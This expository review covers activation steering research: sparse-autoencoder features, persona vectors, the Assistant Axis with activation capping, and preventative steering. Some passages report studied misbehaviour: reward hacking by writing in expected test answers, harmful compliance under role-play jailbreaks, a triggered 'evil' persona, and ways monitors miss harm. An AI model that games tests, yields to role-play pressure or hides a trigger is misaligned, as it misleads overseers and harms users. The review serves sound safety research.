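*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, CVPR 2026) directly measures how often a single feature is both interpretable and useful for control. The autoencoder has 65,536 features and rewrites activations from CLIP, the image encoder that supplies visual input to the language model LLaVA.

The researchers gave each feature two scores. The first measures how well the best available name fits the images that activate the feature. For the second, they showed LLaVA a blank white image, set the feature to 50 and asked the model to say in one word what it saw. This second score is the similarity in meaning between that word and the feature's name. Setting a feature named "dishwasher" made LLaVA answer "dishwasher", but setting one named "file cabinet" produced "fax".

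| | Steers poorly | Steers well |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to read | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| Easy to read | 19.87% | 18.84% |

The cut-offs are the average scores, so these shares depend on the features being compared, not on an outside standard of usefulness. Of the features, 38.7 per cent were easy to read and 43.9 per cent steered well. If the two properties were unrelated, 17 per cent would have both, and the actual figure was only slightly higher. A clear name is therefore only weak evidence that setting a feature will work.

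The autoencoder also lacked features for many wanted concepts. It had features for 96 per cent of a standard list of visual concepts, but for only 55 to 73 per cent of two lists made for ImageNet, its training dataset. It covered 28 per cent of a list of 20,000 common English words.

Kulkarni and colleagues then removed the features with the lowest combined scores, keeping 30,000. They replaced the removed features with a small concept layer for the concepts on a user's list that the remaining features did not cover. They trained this layer to rebuild what the removed features had contributed and to match CLIP's predictions of which concepts an image contains. They also trained it so that its concepts could be read back from the rebuilt activations, which rewards directions that carry their concepts.

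| Features | Readability | Steering, blank image |
|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Removed | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| Added concepts | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Kept and added together | 0.244 | 0.250 |

Most of the improvement in the average came from removing weak features, which doesn't make any remaining feature work better. Much the same scores were also used to choose the features and to evaluate them, so the kept features were bound to look better. The added concepts are the more useful change, because they let a user ask for something the autoencoder had missed. They were the most readable group and steered slightly better than the original average, though less well than the kept features. In an image generator, the combined system improved steering by only about 2 per cent.

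### A working handle and a variable the model uses

Even when setting a feature reliably has the effect its name suggests, the model may not use that feature without intervention. Joshi and colleagues base their argument on this distinction. If adding a direction changes the output, a person can use that direction to control the model's behaviour. Saying that the model "represents honesty" or "has a refusal variable" is a stronger claim, because it means that the model's ordinary computation uses this quantity.

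Increasing a feature's activation can make a chatbot refuse prompts even if that feature caused none of the chatbot's own refusals in the test. Suppose a chatbot refuses whenever 2·a + b is greater than 3, where the activation a rises with harmful requests and b rises with garbled text. All the test prompts are clearly written, so b is always 0 and every refusal comes from a. For example, a harmful request with a = 2 scores 4 and is refused. Adding 4 to b makes the chatbot refuse every prompt, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that b is its refusal variable.

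The mistake matters once the inputs change. If a developer used b to detect harmful requests, the detector would miss every well-written one and flag harmless messages full of typos. The steering experiments could not have revealed this, because they measured only the effects of changing b.

Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three levels. The lowest concerns association, such as whether a reading predicts refusal. The next concerns intervention, or whether changing the reading changes how often the model refuses. The highest concerns whether the model would have refused one particular request if the reading alone had been different. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that the wording of about half could imply more than the method had shown.

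They name several kinds of evidence that would support the stronger claim about a steering direction:

- The direction has the same effect on kinds of input that played no part in finding it.
- Its effect is specific, so that changing it does not also change other concepts.
- Changes to it combine with the model's other computations as they should if the model really used that quantity.

For claims about a model's mechanisms, they recommend also removing the quantity where it occurs naturally. In the example, setting a to 0 on harmful requests would stop the refusals, while setting b to 0 would change nothing. A test that only switches behaviour on can't distinguish a from b.

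The data can also make it impossible to tell two features apart. If every pair of texts that differs in sentiment also differs in topic, a method may find a direction that steers sentiment on all of them and still be unable to separate sentiment from topic. The user discovers this only when a new text changes one without the other. Joshi and colleagues connect this problem to failures other researchers have reported, including steering directions with the wrong strength on unfamiliar inputs and edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when the question is reworded.

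Some researchers reply that a method should be judged by whether it succeeds at well-chosen practical tasks, whatever the model is doing internally. This seems reasonable for a narrow use. A company that wants less toxic replies from a customer-service chatbot can test a direction on its own customers' messages, and keep testing as they change. Joshi and colleagues' argument matters more when the important inputs don't exist yet. A control meant to keep a model refusing under new kinds of attack has to work on prompts nobody has written. Success on existing prompts is a good guide only if it depends on something the model will still use when it processes the new ones.

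## Keeping a chat model's persona within a set range

For some qualities, a developer wants to avoid extremes but has no single target in mind. A chatbot can reasonably be more playful in some conversations than in others, so fixing its playfulness at one value would make some replies worse. In their work on robots, Buurmeijer and colleagues set a permitted range for a reading and changed the activations only when the reading left that range. Researchers have since applied the same idea to the character, or *persona*, that a chat model presents.

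### Computing a direction for a character

In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic introduced *persona vectors*, each of which is a direction in a model's activations for one character trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The model writes responses with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between its mean activations for the two groups.

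Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the same subtraction to a model's whole default character, the helpful "Assistant" that developers train it to play. They listed 275 other roles, from consultants to ghosts, and wrote five instructions for each. Each of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) then answered 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 responses per role. Different characters should answer these questions differently; one asked what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work. A separate language model picked out the responses in which the model fully played the role.

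The researchers averaged the activations for each role, took the average across roles, and subtracted it from the average for the Assistant:

Assistant Axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations in other roles

Suppose a model has two activations, which average (5, 6) when it acts as the Assistant and (2, 2) when it plays other roles. The difference is (3, 4), which scales to (0.6, 0.8) at length 1. This is the direction used in the first steering example, and the reading in that example is the *projection* of the activations onto it. The projection is 7.8 for the Assistant average and 2.8 for the average of the other roles. A high projection therefore means that the activations resemble those the model produces as the Assistant. It does not directly measure whether a reply is safe or true.

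Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without using the Assistant's responses. In each model's middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis, and the Assistant lay close to one end of it. The axis therefore reflects a major difference between characters in these models. When they added the axis to models not yet trained for chat, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often wrote about a spiritual purpose.

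### Raising only the projections that are too low

*Activation capping* keeps the projection at or above a floor, τ. If h is the list of activations and v is the axis scaled to length 1, the method computes

new h = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

With a floor of 5, a projection of 3 gives min(3 − 5, 0) = −2, so the method adds 2·v and the projection rises to 5. If v = (0.6, 0.8), for example, the activations (1, 3) become (2.2, 4.6). A projection of 7 gives min(7 − 5, 0) = 0, so the activations stay the same. Replacing "min" with "max" turns the floor into a ceiling.

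As in the robot and toxicity experiments, the advantage of a floor over constant steering is that it doesn't change replies already in range. It should therefore damage the model's abilities less, though how much less depends on how often ordinary replies fall below the floor.

To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues collected the projections of 912,000 responses, some from the Assistant and some from other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and found that the 25th gave the best balance between preventing harmful answers and preserving abilities. They note that the Assistant's average projection is also near this level.

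Most of those responses were role-play, and the Assistant lies near one end of the axis, so the percentile was probably counted from the Assistant's end. This fits *Social Priors* (2026), which reused the published settings and describes a vector pointing away from the Assistant. If so, the floor would be near the middle of the Assistant's normal range and would slightly shift many ordinary replies.

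Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The researchers tried blocks of neighbouring layers at different depths and chose layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

### Role-play pressure and long conversations

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that pair a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when given the question alone. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60 per cent. Given the initial range, a reduction of that size would still leave harmful answers to about 26 to 35 per cent of the prompts.

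The reduction did not lower the models' overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used the same prompts and tests to choose the floor and layers, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. None of the tests measured fiction or harmless role-play. If a user asks the model to play a pirate, the projection needs to fall, and the floor would prevent that.

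To study longer conversations, the researchers had other language models play the user for up to 15 turns, in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models' projections stayed in the Assistant's range in conversations about coding or writing. They fell much lower in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about the model's own nature.

Lu and colleagues call this fall *persona drift*, but it did not mainly build up gradually. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the projection of the next reply, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the projection had moved since the previous reply. Requests for practical explanations could bring a model back towards the Assistant after a role-play prompt had moved it away.

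The researchers then replayed a few troubling conversations with capping. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user who believed they were uncovering the model's consciousness. In another, Llama had failed to recognise that a distressed user was in crisis. With capping, Qwen's replies were more measured and Llama recognised the distress. But the replays used the original user messages, so the simulated users could not react to the new replies. A few examples are also not enough to estimate how often capping prevents harm in long conversations.

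Coding agents now work for much longer than fifteen turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined coding sessions, one of which had 9,643 steps, and found drift in models from ten organisations. Some of the 23 models drifted almost immediately, while one barely changed early in the session. Replacing the earlier part of the session with a summary did not reliably undo the drift. The study measured drift in what the models wrote, so it does not show whether their projections had also left the Assistant's range.

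### A ceiling on cheating

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compared a permitted range with constant steering. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks whose tests they had corrupted so that the model could pass only by cheating, for example by writing in the expected answers. They derived one of their directions by contrasting passages in which the model decided to cheat with passages in which it declined. They then capped the projection onto this direction during the model's reasoning.

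Without intervention, the model cheated on 27 per cent of the corrupted tasks and solved 75 per cent of the original ones. Ceilings reduced cheating to 3 per cent or less without significantly changing the share of original tasks solved.

Constant steering did at least as well as a ceiling in this experiment, although a ceiling changes the activations less. The researchers trained a vector to make honest statements more likely and cheating less likely, and added the same amount of it at every step of the reasoning. Cheating fell to zero, and the model solved 82 per cent of the original tasks.

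A set of principles in the prompt also reduced cheating to 2 per cent. Meek and colleagues expect such instructions to lose their effect in very long sessions, where software may shorten or discard earlier text, but the main comparison does not show this.

### Steering during training to prevent a trait

Developers can also use *preventative steering*, in which they add the persona vector for an unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards. The vector supplies the trait, so training does not need to change the weights to produce it. Suppose the model reproduces the training text most easily when the trait's projection is 5, and the projection is usually 2. Ordinary training would adjust the weights until the projection reached 5. If the developers add 3, the weights do not need to change to raise the projection, and it returns to 2 when they stop.

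Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested steering during training while teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts that were newer than its training data. Ordinary training raised the model's accuracy on the new facts from about 6 to 93 per cent, but also made it invent more answers. They then compared steering during training with steering only when the model answered questions, setting each to the strength that brought invented answers back to their original level. Accuracy on the new facts was 79 per cent with steering during training and 37 per cent with steering only during answering. Steering during training also preserved the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

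But a general knowledge score can miss other changes. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on text that encourages invented answers, with and without preventative steering, and then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strongest steering | Invention score, strongest steering |
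|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The steering changed refusals far more than the trait it was meant to prevent. MMLU scores did not reveal this change, varying by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength increased. The side effect was welcome here, and may partly have reversed damage from the training text, which seems to have made the models much more willing to comply. Steering with a sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. The larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59 per cent on one safety test, but its results improved slightly on another.

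Tang and colleagues suppressed invention much less than Chen and Arditi did, possibly because they steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer. The two studies also used different training text, and each of Tang and colleagues' results comes from a single run.

### When a direction fails or reverses

A range is useful only if moving the projection has the same effect on new inputs as on those used to find the direction. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that the effect can differ even when the new inputs are of a familiar kind. They made steering vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's opinions and personality, and tested them on Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b.

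In several sets of questions, increasing the steering reduced the model's preference for the wanted answer on almost half the questions. An average gain can hide this, just as it can hide harmful corrections to concepts.

Some of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, although the researchers had balanced the labels when making the vectors. The vectors may therefore have captured features of the question format as well as the intended behaviour.

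Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors on new prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt usually worked under the changed ones, with a correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. They worked less well where the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the two prompts. This is a problem for safety, because developers most need steering where a model behaves unusually. The test used the same kind of questions under every prompt, so it did not cover new tasks.

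Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used Llama 2 and 36 similar sets of questions to look for signs in the training examples that a steering vector would be unreliable. Each example gives a difference between the activations for the wanted and unwanted answers, and the vector is the average of these differences. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), which is close to both, but (3, 1) and (−3, 1) average to (0, 1), which resembles neither. Steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. A developer can check both conditions before using the vector.

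Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning acknowledge a cue in the prompt. On Gemma-3 12B, the vectors, including one that pointed in a different direction from the rest, worked with other cues and question sets. On Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different question sets were moderately similar, but steering had no effect.

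### New tasks and new languages

Meek and colleagues applied the directions from programming to ordinary written requests where the model could also cheat. The projections had a different distribution in the new setting, so the researchers used 91 of the 400 requests to choose new steering settings, including the ceilings, and tested on the other 309. They also retrained their optimised vectors with new examples of honest answers. With these changes, cheating again fell substantially.

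The Assistant Axis can also differ between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed a separate axis for Qwen 3 32B in each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate calculations of the same axis had a similarity of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, so random variation does not explain most of the gap between the two languages. Similarity to the English axis was generally lower for languages with less text on the web, although Chinese was an exception.

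The English axis nevertheless worked in other languages. In tests in nine other languages, using harmful requests with a role-play instruction, steering towards the Assistant reduced clear harmful assistance from 51.1 to 22.9 per cent. Steering away from the Assistant with each language's own axis increased harmful assistance by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering with the English axis did.

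The English floor is a bigger problem because English was the only language in which the model's average default activations were above it. Suppose the floor is 5 and ordinary replies have a projection of 6 in English but 2 in Swahili. Capping would leave the English replies unchanged but add 3 to the projection of the Swahili ones, even when nothing was wrong. It would then act much like constant steering and lose the advantage that justified using a floor. Yoo and colleagues did not run the capped model in the other languages, so they did not measure how much this would reduce its abilities. They also relied on machine translations that no native speaker had checked.

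Directions for other qualities can also work across languages. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) used directions from one language to increase figurative writing in another. The share of text with the intended kind of figurative language rose from 12.1 to 20.4 per cent, averaged over 408 comparisons. The improvement was consistent, but most of the text still lacked the intended feature.

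### Bad behaviour within the permitted range

A model might behave badly even when its projection is within a well-chosen range. The projection is one number computed from thousands of activations, and changes at right angles to the axis don't affect it. In the two-activation example, (5, 6) and (13, 0) both have a projection of 7.8. If the second pair of activations led to a harmful answer, a floor of 5 would not prevent it.

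Lu and colleagues' own results give the objection some support. They had the models play various roles in one reply, then asked a harmful question. The first reply's projection correlated with the rate of harmful answers afterwards at a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for only about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Replies near the Assistant's end of the axis were very rarely followed by harmful ones, which makes a high projection a fairly good sign that role-play won't lead to harm. A low projection can mean many things, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

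The floor may not prevent harm that comes from training. *Social Priors* describes four versions of Qwen 3 32B trained to hold different expectations about AI users. All four moved away from the Assistant along the axis, and capping that movement did not change how strongly they endorsed the claims they had learned. Endorsing a claim is not necessarily harmful, but the result shows that training can instil an attitude that the floor does not control.

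A model can also keep describing itself as a good assistant while it behaves badly. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studied models trained on harmful material, such as bad medical advice. Of the models that gave harmful answers, some identified as misaligned AI systems and others as aligned ones. The study measured what the models wrote, not their projections onto the Assistant Axis, so it is only indirect evidence that the axis would miss the second group.

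The best evidence against the objection comes from directions for the harmful trait itself. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to show an "evil" character, in one case only when a trigger was present. Larger projections onto the evil vector correlated with stronger expression of the trait. Successful role-play attacks raised the projection, while direct harmful requests that failed left it near its usual level. But the researchers already knew which trait to look for, so this does not show that the same vector would detect a model that cheats or deceives for some other reason.

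Some traits may have no usable direction to monitor. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure could not produce a persona vector for certain traits, although a vector from a related model sometimes worked.

How a monitor summarises the readings also matters, because an average could hide a brief peak. Meek and colleagues noticed that the projection onto their cheating direction became especially volatile shortly before the model cheated, which suggested looking for brief peaks instead of a sustained rise. If 99 tokens have a projection of 1 and one has a projection of 20, the average is only 1.19. A ceiling applied to each token would still act on the peak.
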